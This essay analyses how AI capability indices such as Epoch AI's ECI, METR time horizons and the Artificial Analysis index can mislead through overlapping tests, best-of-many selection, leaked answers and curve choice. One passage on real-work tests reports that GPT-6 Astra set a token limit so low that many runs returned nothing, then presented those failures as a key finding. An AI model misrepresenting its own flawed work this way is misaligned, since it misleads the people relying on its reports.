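Analysts can count tests twice, just as they can count chips twice. Suppose models gain 30 percentage points on one benchmark and 6 on another in one year, for an average gain of 18. If the analyst adds a near copy of the first benchmark, on which models also gain 30 points, the average rises to 22, even though the models themselves are the same.

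Fixed category weights limit double counting. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives coding a quarter of the weight, so a new coding test takes weight from other coding tests and not from science. But tests in different categories can still overlap. The current version gives 10% to Terminal-Bench 4.0, under coding, and 15% to Terminal-Bench-Science, under science. The model works by typing commands to a computer in both tests, so being good at this gives it an advantage in 25% of the index.

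In a statistical index such as the ECI, overlapping tests also make the result look more certain than it is. If n tests each measure capability with a typical error of s, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

error of the average = s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

If four tests each have a typical error of 4 ECI points, their average has an error of 2 points when the errors are uncorrelated and 3.7 points when the correlation between them is 0.8. In the second case, an analyst who assumes independence will publish an interval about half as wide as it should be.

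Epoch AI's method assumes that each score is independent of the others once the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise are given. Yet some of the 59 benchmarks are closely related, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, or OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. Epoch AI removes one kind of overlap by counting only the corrected score when a model has taken both the old and the corrected version of a FrontierMath test.

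It is hard to say how much the other tests overlap. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Most of this correlation is harmless, because better models do better on nearly everything. Overlap is a concern when two tests share something beyond general capability, and the higher correlation within categories suggests that tests in the same category do.

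METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a partial remedy. To calculate an interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples from its data, first choosing families of related tasks, then tasks within them, then individual attempts. Ten similar tasks in one family enter or leave the sample together, so they don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

### Scores from different sources

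Two evaluators can get quite different scores from the same model. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. After the adjustment for guessing, the two scores are 53% and 40%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, this difference equals about 5 ECI points, though the effect on a model's overall ECI would be smaller because other benchmarks also count.

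Epoch AI attributes the gap to different test settings but can't say which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts. Formatting can also affect scores. In the same tests, the model Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. It often failed to give its answer in the required format, and such answers score zero.

A larger gap appeared in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, but only 62.7% under the benchmark's standard setup. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the higher score came from a custom setup that let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard setup deletes that reasoning after every move, for all models. The lower score is therefore better for comparing Astra with its rivals,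 and the higher one is probably closer to what Astra can do in practice. An index that used 99.9% for Astra and standard scores for everyone else would credit Astra with the benefit of the setup. (ARC-AGI-3 is not among the ECI's benchmarks.)

The software that runs the tests can affect the results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared two such programs on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes with the first and 164 with the second, while GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes with the first and 6.0 with the second. Much of this is random variation, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the first program.

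Developers can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI accepts that this could bias the ECI. To reduce the bias, it relies on its own tests and on independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. Exaggerated scores would distort the index mainly when some developers exaggerate more than others. If all developers exaggerated equally, the benchmark would simply look easier. Most of the developer-reported scores are for older tests, so uneven exaggeration would mostly distort the early part of the trend.

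### Taking the best of many results

The ECI takes each model's best result on every benchmark, across hosting companies and levels of thinking effort, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. But the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a model averages 50% in every configuration, but each measured score has a random error of about 3 percentage points. The last column assumes a benchmark with a slope of 0.1.

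| Configurations tested | Expected best score | Inflation in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 51.7% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 53.5% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 54.6% | 1.8 |

The errors don't cancel across benchmarks, because the analyst picks the best score on each. Newer models tend to gain more from this, since they come with more settings. GPT-6 Astra has five levels of effort, and testing each through two hosting companies would give ten configurations. If the typical number of configurations rose from one to ten over three years, the index would rise by about 0.6 points a year without any improvement in the models. That is small compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reported for reasoning models, but it could matter when comparing two models that are a point apart.

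To avoid this bias, an analyst can choose the best configuration on half of the questions and publish its score on the other half.

Higher effort often improves the answers, so part of the gain from choosing the best setting is real. But higher effort also costs more. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra costs $0.82 per task at its lowest effort and $3.26 at its highest. A trend in best scores therefore reflects both better models and higher spending per answer.

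### Which tests stay in the index

Index builders prefer tests that still separate the best models, and this affects measured growth. Suppose models gain 20 points on each of two tests in a year and 2 points on each of two others. The average gain is 11 points across all four tests, but 20 if the index builder drops the two with small gains.

Whether to drop tests on which progress is slow depends on why it is slow. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had saturated it. Keeping it would have made progress look slower than it was. But if models were stuck at 30% on a test, removing it would hide a real weakness. Selection can also favor tests on which top models do badly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that these tests may attract the most attention.

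New tests can also change which skills the index measures. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that many of the benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. These benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The essay suggests that this shift could explain some of the ECI's 2024 acceleration, though it calls the evidence far from conclusive.

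Developers know which tests are popular and can train their models to do well on them. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, these models are further behind than they seem. Suppose the best open-weight model is really 10 ECI points behind the frontier, but its developer's focus on benchmarks adds 3 points to its score. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, the model appears to be 6 months behind instead of almost 9.

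Keeping test questions private makes it much harder for a model to memorize the answers, but developers can still train on similar tasks. Artificial Analysis doubled the share of private tests in its index to 40% in September 2026 and raised it to 45% five days later.

### Leaked answers

If a model has memorized the answers to a share m of the questions and gets a share q of the others right, its score is:

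score = m + (1 − m) × q

A model that has memorized a fifth of the answers scores 60% if it would otherwise get 50%, and 92% if it would otherwise get 90%. At a slope of 0.1, those increases add 4.1 and 2.5 ECI points, so the same leak raises the weaker model's ECI more.

Leaked test questions can also create a false trend. The longer a test has been public, the more copies of its questions end up in training data. Suppose successive models correctly answer 50% of the questions they haven't memorized, while the share they have memorized rises from 0% to 10% and then 20%. Their scores rise from 50% to 55% and then 60%, which looks like steady progress.

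Testing a model on material newer than its training data is a good way to check for leaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because exposure to old flaws might have affected the result, OpenAI also built a version of the test for June to August 2026. ExploitBench is one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks, so any effect of exposure would carry over into the index.

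### Straight lines and bends

Even with perfect scores, the shape of a trend depends on the curve that converts them to capability. In the example below, the best score on one test rises from 27% to 50%, 73% and 88% in successive years. The analyst can convert each score p to capability with any of three S-shaped curves:

- logistic: capability = ln(p / (1 − p))
- early-rising: capability = −ln(−ln p)
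- late-rising: capability = ln(−ln(1 − p))

The early-rising curve climbs quickly from 0% and approaches 100% slowly, and the late-rising curve does the opposite. The unit is arbitrary, so the table sets the first year's gain to 1 for each curve.

| Change in score | Gain, logistic | Gain, early-rising | Gain, late-rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
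| 73% to 88% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Depending on the curve, progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down, and these four scores can't tell us which is right.

The same difficulty affects time horizons. *General capability* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719 minutes. (METR's own figure for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes in January 2026, and the difference probably comes from a fitting mistake that METR corrected in March.) The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon, but it is only 1.3 doublings. One doubling corresponds to about 6 percentage points on METR's tasks, so the increase is roughly 8 percentage points in raw score.

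Defenders of the ECI can reply that its scale is not arbitrary once the logistic curve is fixed for all benchmarks. A gain of 10 ECI points then multiplies the odds of success (the expected score divided by the remainder) by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, wherever on the scale the gain occurs. Results from new models could contradict these predictions. If the curve were badly wrong, strong models would keep scoring above the prediction on some kinds of test and below it on others. As long as the predictions hold up, equal steps in ECI have a definite meaning.

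*General capability* argues that other curves can fit the benchmark data just as well, and that even a perfect scale for answering test questions need not be a scale for capability itself. It also acknowledges that the choice of curve changes the broad picture very little, because ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple ranks.

That concession is less reassuring than it sounds. In the table above, the capabilities from the three curves have pairwise correlations of at least 0.98, yet only some of them show progress speeding up. If one model is far ahead of another on one curve, it will usually be far ahead on a different curve too, but an acceleration may disappear when the curve changes.

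### When the set of tests changes

Revisions show how much a trend depends on the choice of tests. In January 2026 METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its set, added 73 and corrected 53 others, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that would take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
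| Time horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Growth between the two | 16-fold | 59-fold |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |

The older model now scored lower and the newer one higher, though neither model had changed. Since 2023, time horizons had grown 4.6-fold a year on the old tasks and 6.9-fold a year on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also retested only 14 of its 33 models, which may explain part of the change. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused the old results for the earliest models.

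The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks. About two-thirds of the tasks behind the new estimate were already in the old set.

Most of the difference between METR's old doubling time of seven months and its new trend since 2024 comes from the later start date. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts the two and treats the faster estimates as the most important news in the update. The old tasks already gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, or tenfold growth a year, and the revision only shortened it to 89 days.

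A new version of a weighted-average index can make old and new scores impossible to compare. The table shows the highest score under successive versions of the Artificial Analysis index. The first two figures come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

| Version | Highest score | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, late 2025 | 73 | |
| 4.0, January 2026 | 50 | GPT-5.2 |
| 4.1, June 2026 | 60 | Claude Fable 5 |
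| 4.1.1, August 2026 | 63 | Claude Opus 5 |
| 4.3, September 2026 | 53 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |

Because the tests got harder, a chart of these scores would wrongly show the best AI getting worse twice. The same model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 in August and 51 in September.

Subtracting a constant from the old scores would not fix this, because the gaps between models changed too. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported that Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.2, on 4 September, put Astra 4 points ahead, and version 4.3, on 9 September, put it 6 points ahead. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra beat Sol by 19 points on the new Terminal-Bench, which has a weight of 10%, so that test accounts for almost 2 points of the lead.

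Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, deals with this by storing scores from different versions separately in a gallery of language models, but many models then drop out of the comparison. In early November, only 15 of the gallery's 110 entries had a score under version 5.0.

The ECI avoids such breaks because Epoch AI re-estimates every model whenever the data change. But its set of benchmarks has grown from 39 to 59, so the mix of skills the index measures has probably changed.

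### Claudiness and what one number hides

Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to the benchmark data to find out what a single score leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of the remaining variation.

The first sum captured about half of the variation. All the benchmarks listed for it had positive weights of similar size, so it measures general capability. The second sum gave positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on the second sum were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

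The evidence for this second dimension is modest, because the dimension was only slightly larger than what the same method finds in random data. Many scores were also missing, and the analysis filled the gaps with estimates based on similar results, which may have affected the pattern. But the pattern fits Anthropic's goal at the time of building models that are good at coding as agents.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first dimension. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Claudiness is slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that explanation is right, a rising index is weaker evidence of progress in skills that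 nobody has trained or tested.

By September 2026, differences between fields were large enough to change which model came first. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores:

| | General ECI | Mathematics ECI | Software ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra's scores in the two fields are 6 points apart, which is about five months of progress at 14 points a year. Someone choosing a model for software work by its general score would pick Astra, although Fable 5.1 scores 3 points higher in software. That lead is uncertain, since the general score of a similar model, Fable 5, had an interval 6.4 points wide that month.

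OpenAI describes Astra as state of the art in software engineering, and some tests support this. Astra and Fable 5.1 tie at 62 in the coding index that Artificial Analysis publishes. Astra scores 56% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 37% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But on DeepSWE, another software test, Astra scores 68% and Sol scores 72%. Even a score for a single field can therefore hide differences that matter to a user.

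## Checking whether a capability index predicts anything

A capability index is more credible if it agrees with results that its builders didn't use. Analysts can test this in four ways.

| Test | Example | What a pass supports | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden scores | Remove a model's WeirdML score and predict it from the remaining data | Benchmarks have something in common, and the index captures it | Whether benchmarks resemble useful work |
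| Dropped components | Remove some benchmarks at random and refit the index | The trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks | Whether the whole set favors certain skills |
| Independent measures | Compare the index with METR's time horizons | Two different methods find the same pattern | Whether both have the same blind spot |
| Results outside benchmarks | Give the top models a researcher's ordinary tasks | The index says something about that kind of work | Whether the same holds for other jobs |

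### Predicting hidden scores

Ho and colleagues tested their scale with tenfold cross-validation. They divided the scores into ten groups, fitted the curve to nine of them, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, and the typical error was 9.9 percentage points. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an error of that size in the middle of the curve corresponds to about 4 ECI points.

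The paper's other statistics imply a typical error of only about 7 points on scores included in the fit. The error is normally larger on scores left out of the fit, because the method estimates 253 values from 1,324 scores and so partly fits the noise. Reporting only the smaller error makes the index look better at prediction than it is.

Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line predicted hidden scores equally well, with a typical error of 9.7 points, so accurate predictions don't prove that the index's scale is the right one.

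Predicting randomly hidden scores is also easier than predicting the future. If the analyst hides one model's score on a mathematics test, the fit still includes that model's other mathematics scores and later models' results on the same test. When Ho and colleagues extended the pre-September 2024 trend forward, it slightly underestimated the following year's models, probably because reasoning models arrived.

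Their later forecast has done better so far. In late 2025 they estimated that frontier capability was rising by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points (11 to 16). Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, that rate gives a forecast of 164 for September 2026 (162 to 167). GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month. This is good evidence that the trend was regular, but it shows only that past values of the index predicted later ones.

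### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of prediction, based on the answers the researchers collected from 65 models to 109,564 individual questions. The questions came from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks. In each of 20 trials, the researchers used 55 models to learn about the questions and kept the other 10 for testing.

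Their method first assumes that a new model resembles the 55 known ones. After each answer, it updates the estimate of the model's abilities and uses the new estimate to choose the next question. A question provides the most information when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly. An otherwise similar question that the model would get right 95% of the time provides only about a fifth as much. The method also favors questions that draw on abilities many tasks share.

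The method predicted a model's scores on 112 held-out tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points after 16 questions and less than 6 points after 128.

Some of that error is unavoidable. Each held-out score comes from 128 questions, so chance alone would make even a perfect prediction miss by about 3 points on average.

Choosing questions that use fewer tokens cut the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. The method also did better than a version with only one ability per model, which suggests that a single index number leaves out some useful information.

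The method had already estimated how hard the questions in the 112 tasks were from the other 55 models, so the tasks were new only to the model being tested. The result therefore doesn't show that the method can predict scores on an entirely new kind of task. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which now lead the ECI, although a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too.

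### Dropping and replacing benchmarks

To test whether a few benchmarks drove their trend, Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55. In 95% of the refits, the rate was between 0.43 and 0.64, or roughly 10 to 15 ECI points a year.

The start date mattered more, since including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered estimated growth by about a quarter, to 0.42 units a year.

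Randomly dropping benchmarks can't reveal a bias that most of them share. If two-thirds of them test mathematical reasoning, about two-thirds of a random selection will too. Ho and colleagues therefore also compared two groups of recent benchmarks: nine for which a leading developer had published a score, and ten for which none had. Capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is about 3 ECI points, or two to three months of progress at the average rate. Random groupings often produced gaps of similar size, so this is not significant evidence that developers tune their models to the tests. With only 19 benchmarks, though, the comparison could easily miss a real effect.

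Rankings of closely matched models are less robust than long-run growth. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, says that Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on the Artificial Analysis index when Astra came out. Two changes to the tests within a week narrowed the lead to 57 to 55 and then to a tie at 53.

A model's ECI score can also change over time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.1 scored 164 in September 2026 and 166 in October. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about seven weeks of frontier progress.

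### Detecting an acceleration

An index could give early warning if AI progress sped up. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew when the acceleration began. They generated a series of models whose capability rose steadily and then faster, gave each model a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and estimated capability from the scores. Their detector fitted two connected lines to the estimated capability of the frontier models, with the break date fitted too, and raised an alarm if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

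With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling of the growth rate, the smallest acceleration reported, within two to three months if all models sped up. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations were hardly any quicker to detect. Noise mattered much more. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long.

Detection may well be slower in practice. If growth doubled from 13 to 26 ECI points a year, the frontier would be about 3 points above the old trend after three months. That gap is about half the width of the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone.

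False alarms are a more serious problem. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the detector still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress has really doubled in speed, and the detector never misses a real case. The probability that an alarm is correct is then:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 23%

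Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

Several analyses have reported an acceleration in 2024:

| Data | Slower rate | Faster rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, from 2023, break in April 2024 | 8 ECI points a year | 16 ECI points a year | 1.95 |
| Ho and colleagues, with earlier data, break in mid-2024 | not given | not given | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 ECI points a year | 14 ECI points a year | 2.3 |
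| METR's time horizons | doubling every 7 months | doubling every 4 months | 1.75 |

The first result fell just short of the detector's threshold of 2, and the third compares two kinds of model rather than two periods. The first three results also rely on largely the same benchmark scores, so they are not independent. METR's tasks provide more independent evidence. Together, the results make a real acceleration in 2024 likely, though its size and exact date are uncertain.

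The ECI shows no clear second acceleration up to September 2026. Epoch AI describes the frontier's rise since the first reasoning models as linear. The best score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 eleven months later, and to 166 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months after that. The rate was about 15 points a year in both periods. But o1-mini's score could plausibly be anywhere from 133 to 138, so the rate could have changed moderately without showing in these figures.

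### Agreement with time horizons

Ho and colleagues also checked their scale against METR's time horizons, which depend on how long tasks take people. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. Their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

Single benchmarks usually did worse. GPQA Diamond explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, even though it tests software work, as most of METR's tasks do. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models.

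The 85% is weaker evidence than it sounds because both measures rise over time, and almost any two tests will rank a 2025 model above a 2023 one. Checking whether the index correctly ranks models released within the same few months would be more informative. Anyone repeating the comparison with the current ECI should also remove METR's results from the index.

### Trying the models on real work

Epoch AI tested six models on the work of its own staff. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (17 November 2026) that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores.

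In an October round of the test, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by hand, according to Epoch AI's page on the lead researcher, *Kelly Hong*. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the score is the share of an employee's requirements that the output met, and that 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely automate the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

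Even so, Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the outputs. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

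A calculation shows why a model can score fairly high but produce so few acceptable results. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements are not independent, and some are much harder than others. But the example shows how capability could rise for a long time with little effect on how many tasks a company can hand over, and then have a large effect quite suddenly.

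The October results are consistent with the ECI's ranking, since Fable 5.1 and Astra were also at or near the top of the index. But they show that an employer can't tell from a high rank whether a model is good enough. Six models and one small research organization are too few to measure how closely ECI scores track work quality in general.

The test also has a selection problem. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If 11 remaining tasks average 65% and the removed one would have scored 100%, including it would raise the average to 68%. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models master, the average could stay flat while models do more of the work, so the number of tasks removed is worth publishing too.

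Other tests outside the usual benchmarks also give low but sometimes fast-rising scores. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as architecture, video and web apps, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out. Some of this gain may come from the new setup, in which, according to The Decoder, the agents had over 30 professional programs and a second agent criticized their drafts.

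In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on such tests to rise along with real usefulness. But they point out that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

Research is harder to specify in advance. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. This early version of the test used only one paper, so the 15% may not be typical.

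### More code, but fewer extra releases

Measures of real work can also mislead if they count an intermediate step instead of the final product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads.

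At the upper figure, coding activity grew 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold, so activity per release more than doubled. An index based on activity would greatly overstate the growth in finished software.

Bottlenecks are one possible explanation. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and the rest goes to planning, review and testing. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes:

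growth in releases = 1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) = 1.3-fold

Even instant coding would increase the number of releases only 1.6-fold. The study's figures don't prove that this is what happened, since developers may also have put more work into each release or started projects they never finished. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure, because one release can contain a small correction and another a whole new product.

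TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports OpenAI's estimate that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Median daily spending on coding agents among OpenAI's researchers reached $2,400. The completion rate is closer to a result than the spending is, but neither measures how much faster OpenAI is making discoveries.

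### Indices inside companies

Companies can measure models and research that outsiders never see, but outsiders must take much of the result on trust. Outsiders can partly check Anthropic's version of the ECI because it uses some public benchmarks and scores models that Epoch AI also rates. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version and 142.7 on Epoch AI's, while o3 scores 149 and 147.1. This agreement is reassuring for older models, but it provides little evidence about the accuracy of scores for unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, or about the effect of Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

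Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had also risen at a steady rate and that the company saw no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment. Outsiders can compare this result with Argon's public ECI of 166, which Mantell and Stewart describe as the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February. However, they can't use the public score to check the internal trend or Google's explanation for Argon's above-trend result.

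A steady trend in an index also doesn't show what is driving progress. In November, The News International reported that Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu had called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains. He could be right even if the trend is steady, because AI's contribution may have offset a slowdown elsewhere, or the gains may be too recent to change the trend.

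Anthropic let METR, an outside evaluator, examine its internal evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of this speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

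This doesn't necessarily conflict with the steady ECI. METR examined one company's internal data and a narrower set of tasks, while the public trend follows the best released model from any company. A recent acceleration inside Anthropic could take months to appear in that trend.

METR's access makes its estimate more credible than a figure from Anthropic alone. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can compare METR's conclusion with the scores of released models, but they can't recalculate the twofold estimate or tell how much it depends on the redacted material. Anthropic could make later claims easier to check without revealing its methods by giving METR dated forecasts of its next models' scores on public benchmarks. Outsiders could then compare the forecasts with the results after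 release.
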